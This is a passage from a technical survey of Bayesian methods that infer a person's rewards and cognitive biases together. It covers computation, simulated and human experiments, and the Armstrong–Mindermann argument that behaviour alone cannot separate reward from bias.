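The layout of the code can set the bias prior by accident, because layouts that all look neutral can give different priors. Suppose a program first flips a fair coin for "biased or not", then picks one of four biases with equal probability. Noisy rationality gets a prior of one half and each bias gets one eighth. If the program instead chose among all five models with equal probability in one step, each would get one fifth.

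Reichelt and colleagues criticize these weights because they can be unstable when every model is wrong or the inference is approximate. They suggest alternatives such as stacking, which optimizes the weights for predictive accuracy.

### Why a flexible model pays for its flexibility

A bias model's marginal likelihood is an average over its whole prior. The probabilities a model assigns to all possible behaviours must add up to one, so a model that could explain almost anything assigns little probability to the behaviour we observed. If we scored each model by its best fit instead, the most flexible model in the library would always score highest, because a model with more parameters can fit more kinds of behaviour.

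To see the size of the effect, suppose we know reward A is correct and have two models of the person, Boltzmann rationality and a flexible discounter whose k is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. With k = 0, the flexible model is identical to the Boltzmann model, so its best fit is never worse than the Boltzmann model's.

If the person chooses L five times in a row, the Boltzmann model gives this a probability of 0.78. The flexible model gives it 0.78 with k = 0 but only 0.003 with k = 1, for an average of 0.39. These choices favor the simpler Boltzmann model by two to one, because the flexible model put half its prior on a kind of discounting that didn't occur.

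If the person instead chooses S five times in a row, those choices favour the flexible model by about 300,000 to one. The penalty for flexibility is small compared with the gain from explaining choices that the simpler model can't. Its size depends on the parameter priors. It is at most a factor of two in this example, but it would be a factor of ten if k had ten equally likely values and only one fitted.

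Evans and colleagues found a similar effect in the lunch-route study. Among the explanations they compared for a single walk, those based on temptation scored lower than those based on false beliefs or on liking one donut shop more than the other. Alice would set out for the cafe and then give in only if she valued the cafe slightly more than the donuts. Few of the utilities the prior allows meet this condition, so most versions of the temptation model predict a different walk.

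The penalty applies to spread-out predictions, regardless of how many parameters a model has or whether it helps us learn about rewards. If the reward is again unknown and the person chooses S five times, the marginal likelihood is 0.07 for the Boltzmann model, 0.29 for hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, and 0.53 for the two-step planner. The two-step planner scores highest because it makes one firm prediction. But it makes the same prediction under both rewards, so the more weight it gets, the less the observer learns about how much the person values L.

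### The cost of planning

Step 2 takes nearly all the computing time. If the three restaurant values, the discount strength and the noise level each have ten possible settings, there are 100,000 combinations for naive planners and another 100,000 for sophisticated ones, each with its own planning problem. Adding another parameter with ten settings multiplies the work by ten, so even a 3,000-fold speed-up offsets only three more parameters.

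One plan can sometimes cover several combinations. In the version of the Boltzmann model where the person expects to make no later mistakes, the noise level doesn't affect the values of her actions, so one plan covers every noise level. Evans and colleagues' agents need a separate plan for each noise level.

Solving even one planning problem can take a lot of computation. According to Rawat and Rust, the number of operations needed to update every state once is roughly the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For four actions on a 21-by-21 map, that is up to about 780,000 operations, and the planner needs many such updates when the discount factor is close to one. Policy iteration, an alternative, needs only a few rounds, but the number of operations in each is about the cube of the number of states, or 86 million here.

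The number of states is the bigger obstacle. Six continuous quantities, such as the positions and speeds of a few cars, give a million states with ten grid points each. Every added quantity multiplies that number by ten, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case when states and actions are continuous.

### Sampling instead of listing

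When there are too many combinations to list, the usual approach is Markov chain Monte Carlo. The sampler starts at one combination, proposes a small change, and accepts or rejects it based on how probable the new combination is relative to the current one. Over a long run, it visits each combination in proportion to its posterior probability. The sampler rarely visits implausible rewards, but Ramachandran and Amir's original method still has to solve a planning problem for every reward it proposes.

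The models in a library have different numbers of parameters, which makes the joint posterior harder to sample. Reversible-jump sampling, which dates from 1995, handles this by letting the sampler propose a change of model. The sampler draws a value for k when it moves from the Boltzmann model to the hyperbolic one, and discards k when it moves back. The acceptance rule corrects for the extra draw, so the share of time the sampler spends in each model estimates that model's posterior probability.

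These jumps often fail. Suppose the sampler has reached the explanation that someone prefers the cafe but gives in to temptation. If it proposes to drop the temptation and keep everything else, the result is someone who prefers the cafe and isn't tempted. That explains a month of donut lunches poorly, so the sampler will almost always reject the move. To reach the other good explanation, it would have to change the bias and the reward together.

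Better proposals can help the sampler move between models. Yin and Jiao (2025), in *A Novel Framework Using Variational Inference with Normalizing Flows to Train Transport*, train neural networks to propose parameter values in the new model, and report that their sampler switches models faster than earlier ones. The same networks give estimates of the marginal likelihoods. For a library of five or ten models, estimating each marginal likelihood separately, without jumping between models, may be simpler.

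Variational inference avoids the long run of samples by adjusting a distribution from a convenient family until it is as close as possible to the posterior. Yin and Jiao (2026), in *Structured Dimension-Matched Joint Variational Transdimensional Inference*, do this for the models and their parameters at once. They tested it on a regression problem in which each of seven predictors could be included or left out, making 128 models. A library of seven biases that are each present or absent would have the same structure. After 30,000 training steps, the learned model probabilities still differed from those from a long reversible-jump run, with about a quarter of the probability on the wrong models.

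They also prove something that matters for any library. Even when the model probabilities are chosen as well as possible, each model's weight comes out as

(bias prior) × (marginal likelihood) × exp(−gap)

where the gap measures how badly the convenient distribution fits that model's true posterior. Models that are easy to approximate therefore get too much weight. Suppose the approximation in the running example is perfect for the Boltzmann model and has a gap of 1 for the hyperbolic one. After one choice of S, the probability of hyperbolic discounting would come out as 0.44 instead of 0.68, and the observer would wrongly think noisy rationality the likelier explanation. Noisy rationality usually has the fewest parameters, so errors in this direction seem quite likely in practice.

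### Larger environments

The most effective way to cut the cost of planning has been to run the calculation backwards. Finding action values from a reward means solving a planning problem. But if we start from the action values of a perfect planner, rearranging the Bellman equation gives the reward in one step:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) × maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) introduces ValueWalk, a sampler that proposes action values and computes the rewards from them. On a grid with 144 states, it took 0.77 seconds per effectively independent sample, compared with 246 seconds for Ramachandran and Amir's method.

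ValueWalk is still slow on harder problems, taking 2 to 19 hours on simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, August 2026) introduced QVIRL, which combines the same trick with variational inference. A neural network gives a mean and a spread for each action value, as well as the correlations between action values, and the rearranged Bellman equation turns these into a distribution over rewards. On 100 random grids, QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for AVRIL, an earlier variational method. QVIRL also learned to play the video games Pong and Space Invaders from demonstrations, using only the pixels on the screen, which no earlier Bayesian method of this kind had done.

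QVIRL assumes Boltzmann rationality with a known noise level. Its grid and video-game tests used simulated experts who chose actions that way, so its well-calibrated intervals are evidence only about the computation, not about how QVIRL would perform with a person who is tempted or mistaken.

The ValueWalk paper notes that another bias model would just mean a different likelihood. That is true of Bayesian inference in general, but the shortcut of computing the reward from action values in one step doesn't suit every bias. It should carry over to false beliefs, since the rearranged equation works equally well with the probabilities the person believes, and to a person with a lower constant discount factor. It doesn't carry over directly to a two-step planner or a naive hyperbolic discounter, because their action values change with the number of steps left or the delay, so no single set of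 values gives the reward in one step.

Another approach is to do the planning computation once, in advance. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues et al., 2024) trains a network that takes a person's parameters and what she perceives, and returns the action she would choose. The network learns directly from the cost function, so it doesn't need solved example problems. Training took ten minutes, and drawing 20,000 samples from the posterior for a typical set of 60 trials then took ten seconds. The parameters include the person's beliefs as well as her costs, so this is a form of joint inference. The method can also compare models.

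A library could have one such network for each bias model. But the tasks Straub and colleagues studied involve a single movement or estimate at a time, with no sequence of choices to plan. A network for a hyperbolic discounter in a maze would have to learn her behaviour for every reward and every k, which is much harder.

The closest work so far in realistic scenes is by Banerjee and colleagues, who recovered the attentional biases of simulated drivers in road scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, using 80 simulated drives for each set of biases. They searched for the single best-fitting set without computing a posterior, and they mention inferring rewards and biases jointly as a possible extension.

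It may also be possible to avoid running the whole library. *AutoToM* (2025) starts with one proposed model of the agent, runs the inference, and changes the model if the results are too uncertain. This avoids solving a planning problem for most candidate models. But a library built in response to the behaviour has no bias prior fixed in advance. The rule for proposing the next model acts as the prior instead, and how the rule favours some models over others is much harder to inspect than a list of probabilities.

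## What experiments have found

Experimenters can test whether joint inference recovers what people want only if they already know what those people want. In the early studies, published between 2016 and 2022, Evans and colleagues addressed this by comparing their model's conclusions with those of human judges. Later researchers mostly simulated people whose rewards and biases they had chosen. Simulation provides a known answer to check against, but real people may err in ways that nobody thought to simulate.

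### Donuts twice, the cafe once

Evans and colleagues gave each restaurant in their lunch-route model two rewards, one on arrival and one a step later. A restaurant with a large reward on arrival is tempting to a nearby hyperbolic discounter, even if another restaurant is worth more in total.

Their main test uses three lunches by the same person. She ends up at a donut shop twice and at the vegetarian cafe once, and on the way to the cafe she takes Beth's long route, which avoids the donut shop. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, although counting lunches alone would suggest that she prefers donuts. Temptation can explain the donut lunches even if she likes the cafe better, and the detour makes most sense for someone who wants the cafe but doesn't trust herself near donuts. The probability rises if the prior makes very noisy choices less likely.

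If the model leaves out temptation, it infers instead that she prefers donuts and can explain her detour only as random error. With that much randomness, it can't predict much about her next lunch.

Evans and colleagues then asked 50 people which place she preferred, and 54% said the cafe. They report a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, but with 50 people that is only about one standard error. The 95% margin should be about 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 68%. The result therefore doesn't show that most people would choose the cafe. The 54% is also hard to compare with the model's 0.59, because if every judge had been 59% sure of the cafe and given the answer they thought more likely, all of them would have said the cafe. The result does count against the idea that people take the most frequent choice to be the preferred one, since then hardly anyone would have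 picked the cafe.

Two other experiments tested how people explain the walkers' behavior. In the first, 120 people were split into two groups, one judging Alice's walk, which ends at the donut shop, and the other judging Beth's detour. They had already seen two lunches that suggested the walker preferred the cafe, and they knew that the walker had accurate information about the restaurants. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3, and gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth was avoiding it. Explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk received lower ratings.

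In the second experiment, people saw a single walk, with no earlier lunches, and weren't told that the walker knew the area. They wrote their own explanations, 31 people for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. This time they mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. For example, Alice might not have known that a nearer donut shop was open, or Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. The model's three leading explanations for each walk matched the participants'. Few people gave an explanation that the model couldn't represent, which is some evidence that the library covered what people consider in this simple setting.

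All three experiments evaluated the models against human judgement. The walkers were fictional, so they had no true preferences to recover. If people blame temptation too readily, a model that agrees with them will make the same mistake. Evans and colleagues argued that people are good at this kind of inference in simple, familiar settings, and they called finding a better standard a priority for later work.

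### When a bias reveals more than rational behaviour

Chan and colleagues placed their simulated people in 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Each of three states carried a reward with four possible values, giving 64 possible reward functions. The observer watched 3, 15 or 30 steps and updated its beliefs using exact Bayesian inference.

The observer's score was its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward, so lower is better. An observer that gives all 64 rewards equal probability scores ln 64, or about 4.16, and one that gives the true reward a probability of 1 scores zero.

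In the first set of tests, the observer knew which bias the person had and how strong it was. With enough data, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the observer learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person. With 30 steps, moderate optimism was the most informative. The second most informative was a distortion that makes outcomes seem almost equally likely, so that an 80% chance of success seems like 53%. Random error also helped. This comparison favours the biases somewhat, because it sets the best of several strengths against a single rational planner. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially the extreme ones.

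A small change to the running example shows how a bias can help the observer. Suppose L is worth either 10 or 20, S is still worth 4, and the person makes no random errors. A person who perceives both options at full worth takes L in either case, so the observer learns nothing. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 perceives L as worth 2.5 or 5. She takes S in the first case and L in the second, so the observer can tell from her choice what L is worth.

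The same bias makes the observer's task harder with the original rewards, A and B. So whether a bias reveals or hides a reward depends on which rewards the observer is trying to tell apart.

Chan and colleagues found similar patterns in a five-by-five grid with slippery ice, holes and two rewards. In one layout, a rational walker always takes a detour to the larger, more distant reward. A walker who plans five steps ahead goes to the smaller, nearer reward if it has any value, so an observer can tell from her route whether it does.

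They also simulated a driver merging between two slower cars. The observer had to work out how much the driver cared about keeping to a target speed, with four possible answers. The driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the observer knew which.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 1.38 | 0.25 |

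With four equally likely answers, the prior alone scores ln 4, or 1.39. The observer therefore learned almost nothing from the driver who planned furthest ahead, because she merged between the cars whatever her reward. Drivers who planned less far ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed, and otherwise merged too.

Chan and colleagues also proved that choices made with random error can reveal more about rewards than perfect choices do. Suppose one option is worth nothing and another is worth some positive whole number. A perfect chooser always takes the second option, whatever the number is. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 0.5 takes it with probability 0.62 if it is worth 1 and 0.73 if it is worth 2, so an observer could work out the number from enough choices. But the observer has to know β, because doubling β and halving the reward gives the same probabilities.

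### Treating a biased person as merely noisy

A person's exact bias is hard to know, so Chan and colleagues also tested an observer with the wrong model. It assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 for people who had other biases, and its inferences became much worse. The drop was far larger than the differences between one correctly modelled bias and another, and for some biases the observer did worse than if it had kept its prior.

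In one example, a walker on the ice sees only four steps ahead. She heads for the reward at the bottom of the grid because she doesn't notice the one at the top. An observer who assumes she has seen both concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, and will never be able to correct this mistake from the data.

In the running example, updating on a choice with the wrong model of the human can be worse than not updating at all. If the human is a two-step planner, who ignores L, and rewards A and B are equally likely, keeping the prior gives a log loss of 0.69. If the observer instead assumes Boltzmann rationality and updates on a single choice, the expected log loss rises to 1.33, because the observer treats a choice of S as strong evidence for reward B.

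In many of the tests, an observer with an approximately correct bias model still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. This held when the observer had the type of bias right but its strength wrong, and when the observer confused the two kinds of short-sightedness, treating a person with a fixed planning limit as one with a low discount factor, or the reverse.

In the running example, suppose the person is a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 whose true reward is A. In ten choices she will typically take S about seven times and L about three times. An observer who knows her bias then favours reward A by 1.9 to one. An observer who thinks k is 0.5 wrongly favours reward B, but only by 1.5 to one. The Boltzmann observer favours reward B by nearly five million to one.

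### Fitting only the noise level

Some of the harm could come from fixing β. An observer who expects few mistakes will read too much into each choice, and might do better by learning from data how noisy the person is. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with 1,000 candidate reward functions in simulated grids where the colour of each square determines its reward. The observer first estimated β from five pieces of feedback on each of four tasks with known rewards, then used that estimate to infer an unknown reward from five more.

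They compared this fitted β with a default of 1 and with an observer who had the correct bias model. They measured regret, the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward. Fitting β reduced regret for short-sighted people and for people with the extremal bias, who care mainly about the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help for optimists, and regret grew as their bias became stronger.

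The reason seems to be that no single β describes an optimist. Ghosal and colleagues calculated the best-fitting β for each reward function, assuming unlimited data. For short-sighted people, it barely changed between reward functions, so an estimate from the practice tasks carried over to new ones, but for optimists it varied much more. When the optimism was very strong, no reward function made a Boltzmann chooser behave much like the biased person, and all the candidates were about equally far off.

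A close fit can also be misleading. When the discount factor was 0.1, a Boltzmann model matched the short-sighted person's behaviour well, and the best β was stable. But many different rewards matched the behaviour about equally well, so the observer using the fitted model still did worse than the one with the correct bias model. An observer can't detect this problem from the fit alone.

If β can't be estimated well, it is safer to guess too low than too high. In the running example, a single choice of S is fourteen-to-one evidence. An observer who assumes β = 1 would treat it as about 330 to one, and one who assumes β = 0.25 would treat it as about three to one. If reward A is correct and the choice was a slip, the high guess misleads the observer far more. Ghosal and colleagues proved more generally that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability that the model assigns to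 that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

In their study of seven people, unlike in the other early experiments, the researchers told participants what to value, so they knew the rewards they were trying to recover. Each participant worked with five reward functions and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth. Fitting β was especially useful when the system could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. But this design assumes that people make the same errors when pursuing an assigned goal as when pursuing their own, and someone told to collect points on coloured squares is unlikely to feel the kind of temptation a donut shop creates.

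### Learning the bias model from data

A designer could also have a neural network learn how a person plans, without writing down any biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with a value iteration network, whose layers perform something like repeated Bellman updates but learn the details from examples. Once the network can turn rewards into the person's policy, the system infers a reward by adjusting a candidate until the network's output matches the observed behaviour.

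The method assumes that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. It also needs either the true reward for some of the tasks or the assumption that the person is close to optimal. Otherwise, it could infer that a person pursuing a goal is trying to avoid it.

Shah and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of person on 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or penalising squares. Six were optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident planners, and the other six were the same planners with Boltzmann noise. The system received 8,000 policies, each specifying what the person would do in every square. When some rewards were known, 7,000 policies came with their rewards, and the system inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. The score is the reward an optimal planner would earn by acting on the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum possible.

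| Simulated person | Network assumes optimality | Network assumes Boltzmann | Network learns the bias from known rewards | Exact planner, no bias modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 98.1% |
| Naive | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 96.1% |
| Short-sighted | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 87.5% |
| Boltzmann | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 8.7% |
| Naive, with noise | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 47.7% |
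| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 71.9% |

On average, learning the bias beat assuming Boltzmann rationality by about ten percentage points. The version that was given no rewards and instead assumed near-optimality averaged about 86%. The gains were largest for the noisy naive and noisy sophisticated planners, at more than 20 points. For noisy overconfident planners, learning from known rewards scored 79.2%, worse than the 84.1% from assuming Boltzmann rationality.

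These gains look less impressive beside the last column, which shows results for an exact planner that replaces the network and ignores bias. It did better than the learned model for all five kinds of biased person who made no random errors. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy hurt performance more than learning the bias helped. But the exact planner failed badly with most of the people who did make random errors, so those errors were a much bigger problem here than systematic bias.

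The test may partly explain this result. Shah and colleagues point out that a person who eventually reaches the best square shows the observer where it is, and that going there and staying earns nearly the full reward, even if the observer doesn't know how much the person values anything else. A misjudged bias could matter more in a harder test that required the observer to infer what the person would give up to reach that square.

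Choosing the method that best predicts a person's actions can mean choosing one that infers their rewards badly. In one variant, Shah and colleagues trained a network and the rewards together, without starting from an optimal planner or knowing any rewards. When they moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, this variant predicted an optimal person's actions 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the same method with an optimal starting point. But acting on its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum, compared with 88.5% for the method with the optimal starting point.

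In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) greatly improved on these scores by training a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner. They reran the grid test with 5,000 training examples and came close to the maximum score for all 12 kinds of person. They suggest that the earlier method lost accuracy because it first learned a planner and then had to invert it.

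They prove that, with enough data and a suitable network, their method's answer approaches the average reward under the correct posterior. The method does this without ever identifying a bias. The mix of people in the training data effectively serves as the prior over biases. If short-sighted people are common in training, the network will interpret new behaviour as if short-sightedness were common, and its conclusions will be inaccurate for a population where it is rare.

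The approach can handle behaviour that no planning model would explain. In one test, a simulated robot arm reached towards where an object should go but never picked it up. The method used these gestures to infer a reward function good enough to train a robot to move the object. That robot scored 0.82 on a measure of closeness to the goal, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward. But the method's network had learned from 1,280 tasks with known rewards, which are not available for real people.

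### Closer to real people

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have tested a Bayesian library of several bias types on real people and checked the inferred rewards against known ones. The direct evidence for the method comes from simulations and small domains. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have some of the parts such an experiment would need.

Banerjee and colleagues first simulated 1,000 drivers on a small grid, before moving to realistic road scenes. Each driver had a different tendency to notice or ignore ice, traffic cones and parked cars. Given the reward and 125 drives per driver, they inferred all three tendencies at once. Their estimates were accurate for ice and cones but less so for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that almost all drivers attend to parked cars, whatever their habits. This difficulty could be general, since people's biases may be hardest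 to detect when mistakes are most serious.

Another experiment tested whether a model with the wrong reward could explain behaviour caused by a bias. The simulated driver tended to overlook ice, while the model fitted to its behaviour had unlimited attention, a bonus for driving on ice, adjustable noise and an adjustable discount factor. The fitted model drove more erratically than the simulated driver and largely avoided one of two ice patches that the driver had crossed about equally often. In this scene, at least, the wrong reward could not fully reproduce the effects of the bias.

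*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) infers preferences and several decision-making imperfections together, though its subjects are language models. The model includes discounting, one-step planning, random error, a tendency to repeat earlier actions and occasional choices unrelated to value. All of these can operate at once, so it is one large model with a parameter for each. Some parameters overlap, because an agent that discounts the future completely behaves like one that plans a single step ahead.

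The language models played three games in which their own payoff could conflict with other players' payoffs, equality or the environment. Abels and colleagues told the models which of these to care about, using 24 different profiles, and compared the inferred preferences with these intended ones. The two broadly matched, but the inferred preferences varied between games and between language models. The researchers predicted held-out choices better when they allowed for imperfect decisions than when they assumed optimal planning. A mismatch with a profile is hard to interpret, because the inference may have failed or the language model may not have adopted the preferences it was told to have.

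The closest study of real people is *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* by Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026). They used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway to infer both a reward function and how far ahead people looked in each situation. They first trained several planners that shared one reward but looked different distances ahead, then found the mixture of planners that best matched people's actions in each situation.

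Allowing for limited foresight raised the share of actions predicted correctly from 55% to 65% for pedestrians and from 63% to 72% for drivers. A system that only copied behaviour, with no reward function, did better, at 69% and 79%. The reward inferred when allowing for limited foresight had a correlation with the standard method's reward of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, not far below the correlation between two training runs of the same method. Nobody knows which of the two rewards is closer to what the participants wanted.

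Kim and colleagues therefore looked for outside evidence on the bias instead. Anxious pedestrians varied their planning depth less, but this link was weaker and no longer statistically significant after accounting for people's scores. More impulsive drivers changed their planning depth more when another car was close ahead, and this link remained after the same adjustment. However, the measure used to find it agreed only weakly from one training run to the next.

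## Why behaviour alone cannot separate reward from bias

Kim and colleagues inferred two different rewards from the same people's actions and had no way to tell which was closer to what those people wanted. Watching them for longer might not have helped, because some combinations of reward and bias predict exactly the same behaviour, and no amount of that behaviour can distinguish them.

### Three people who choose alike

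In the running example, three different people would each choose S with probability 0.68:

- someone with reward B, who values L at 2.5 and has no bias beyond Boltzmann noise
- someone with reward A, who values L at 10 but discounts hyperbolically with k = 1
- someone with reward A who believes that L arrives only one time in four

All three perceive L as worth 2.5, and their choices depend only on perceived value.

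Suppose an observer watches 100 choices, 68 of them S. This record counts against some explanations. A hyperbolic discounter with reward B would choose S with probability 0.84, which makes the record about 4,000 times less likely than it is under the three explanations above. But those three all assign the same probability to any given run of choices, so their relative odds stay where the observer first set them, however many choices the observer sees.

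Two combinations of reward and bias model are observationally equivalent if they predict the same behaviour in every situation observed. This is only a problem when the rewards differ. The hyperbolic discounter and the person with the false belief both value L more than S, so someone trying to give them what they value wouldn't need to tell them apart, but would need to distinguish them from the Boltzmann chooser, who values S more.

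The tie doesn't depend on a lucky choice of numbers. If k can take any value, a hyperbolic discounter chooses S with probability 0.68 whenever

value of L = 2.5 × (1 + 3k)

This gives 2.5 for k = 0, 6.25 for k = 0.5, and 17.5 for k = 2. Anyone on this line with k above 0.2 values L more than S. The choices determine one number, but the explanation has two that can vary.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

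Other situations can distinguish these two models. If L arrived immediately, for example, the hyperbolic discounter would nearly always take it and the Boltzmann chooser usually wouldn't. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that no set of situations is enough to separate reward from bias if the observer allows every possible bias model.

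They assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy and exactly how the environment responds to each action, so further watching would add nothing. To keep things simple, the policy picks one definite action in each situation. A planner, their term for a bias model, is any function p that turns a reward function R into a policy π. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with

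p(R) = π

To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π for every reward. Then p(R) = π for the given reward R.

This planner describes someone whose behaviour has nothing to do with what she wants. Rejecting it as contrived wouldn't solve the problem, because many other planners also produce π for R. One of them plans perfectly for every reward function except R. All these planners fit the behaviour perfectly, so an observer who wants to exclude them needs a reason that doesn't come from the behaviour.

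Behaviour also rules out few planners. It excludes only those that would not produce the policy π under any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be without a further assumption.

An assistant might still hope to act safely without knowing the reward. To see how far this is possible, define the regret of a policy as the reward it gives up compared with the best policy:

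Reg(π, R) = (best possible total under R) − (total that π earns under R)

Everitt and colleagues had proved a bound on regret for corrupted reward signals, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it here. Whatever policy π the assistant follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (the largest regret of any policy under any reward)

An assistant that sees only behaviour can't guarantee regret below M/2, where M is the largest gap between the best and worst policies under any possible reward function. Under the reward function with that gap, the assistant's policy earns something between the best and the worst. If it falls in the lower half of that range, its regret is at least M/2. If it falls in the upper half, reversing the sign of every reward makes the worst policy the best and puts the assistant's policy at least M/2 below it. Both reward functions fit the person's behaviour, so the assistant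 can't rule out either. With two options and no idea which one the person wants, tossing a coin achieves this bound, and no policy does better.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations isn't enough to infer rewards from behaviour. In many other problems, countless answers fit the data, and people usually choose between them by preferring simple ones. For example, infinitely many curves pass through a set of points on a graph, but a straight line through them is a better guess than a squiggle.

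Kolmogorov complexity measures how complex an explanation is by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A simplicity prior gives more probability to explanations with shorter programs.

If a planner and reward fit the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward produces the policy. A program that outputs both therefore needs only one more short instruction to output the policy. So no planner and reward that fit the behaviour can have a description much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.

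Three absurd explanations come very close to this minimum:

| What the person wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since every reward is zero | She carries out the policy whatever the rewards are |
| To do exactly what she does, with a reward of 1 for the policy's action and 0 for any other | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid exactly what she does, with a reward of −1 for the policy's action and 0 for any other | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

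Each of these explanations can be written as the policy plus a few lines of code, but none would be useful to an assistant. If every reward is zero, nothing the assistant does matters. If the person wants to do exactly what she does, she never makes a mistake, and if she wants to avoid doing it, every step she takes is a mistake.

Even the right explanation has a rival that is almost as simple. Suppose the right planner is p and the right reward is R. Define a new planner, −p, that reverses the sign of any reward before planning, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Applied to the reward −R, it gives

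−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

which is the same policy. In the running example, this would be someone who values S at −4 and L at −10, discounts L to −2.5, and leans towards whichever option seems worse. She chooses S with probability 0.68. Describing her takes only two more minus signs than describing the hyperbolic discounter with reward A, so simplicity hardly separates what a person wants from its exact opposite.

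Two explanations of the same behaviour can assign opposite rewards and both look plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who has a full house and calls a bet. Only four of a kind would beat her, which is unlikely given the cards, but her opponent has been playing very confidently. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he probably will. In this hand, the two rewards are exact negatives of each other, and both ways of estimating who will win are sensible. Seeing her play when she knew his cards would help, but only because we would then assume that she acts on what she knows.

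### How strong is the simplicity result?

A simplicity prior prefers the absurd explanations only if the reasonable one is longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but don't prove. They argue partly from how detailed human biases are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the policy already includes what a person would pay in each case, so this detail alone doesn't make the reasonable explanation longer than the policy.

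Armstrong and Mindermann's better argument is that separating what people want from the errors they make requires judgements that the policy doesn't determine. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. If a reasonable explanation has to include such judgements, it contains information that the policy lacks. Armstrong and Mindermann add that nobody has found a simple way to get from behaviour to a reasonable explanation, but this is weaker evidence because a simple way could exist that nobody has found yet.

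Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. Counting the program's running time as well as its length still leaves the absurd explanations among the simplest. Penalising only the reward's complexity favours the explanation in which every reward is zero, and penalising only the planner's complexity favours the one in which the person always takes the highest immediate reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three absurd explanations. But an explanation could still meet that requirement by using the zero reward in half the situations and a reward for doing whatever the person does in the other half.

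The result also depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is the single character "0" and every alternative is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which steps such as reversing a sign take little code, but they leave it to intuition how short that code must be. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit of program, an explanation 20 bits longer than another is about a million times less probable. Two explanations could therefore be about equally simple in their sense while the prior strongly favours one of them, which may not be the right one.

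For a library of candidate models, the most important limit of these theorems is that they allow every planner, including ones no psychologist would consider. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs some assumptions that behaviour can't supply, and that people must share such assumptions because they often agree about each other's mistakes.

### More unknowns than numbers

Strange planners aren't the only source of the problem. Rawat and Rust consider someone who chooses optimally given her beliefs, with noise of a known form, but whose rewards, beliefs and discount factor are all unknown. Write |S| for the number of states and |A| for the number of actions. By their count, the number of unknowns is

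1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

The 1 is the discount factor. The middle term counts the rewards, once the reward of one action in each state is fixed as a reference point. The last term counts the person's beliefs about how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities of the actions in each state add up to one.

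With ten states and two actions, there are 211 unknowns and ten numbers to infer them from. The beliefs about each action in each state must add up to one, which lowers the number of unknowns to 191, still far more than ten. A library of candidate models adds further unknowns, such as how steeply the person discounts or how far ahead she plans.

Counting shows how much economists have to assume to get an answer, though not which unknowns are ambiguous or whether the ambiguity matters. They often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities and that the discount factor is known. These assumptions leave only the rewards unknown and make the two counts equal. They also rule out the person who thinks L arrives one time in four, and do so before anyone has looked at her choices.

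The reference points are assumptions too. If an economist sets the reward of some action to zero but the person likes or dislikes it, the model can fit the person's behaviour perfectly and still get their other rewards wrong.

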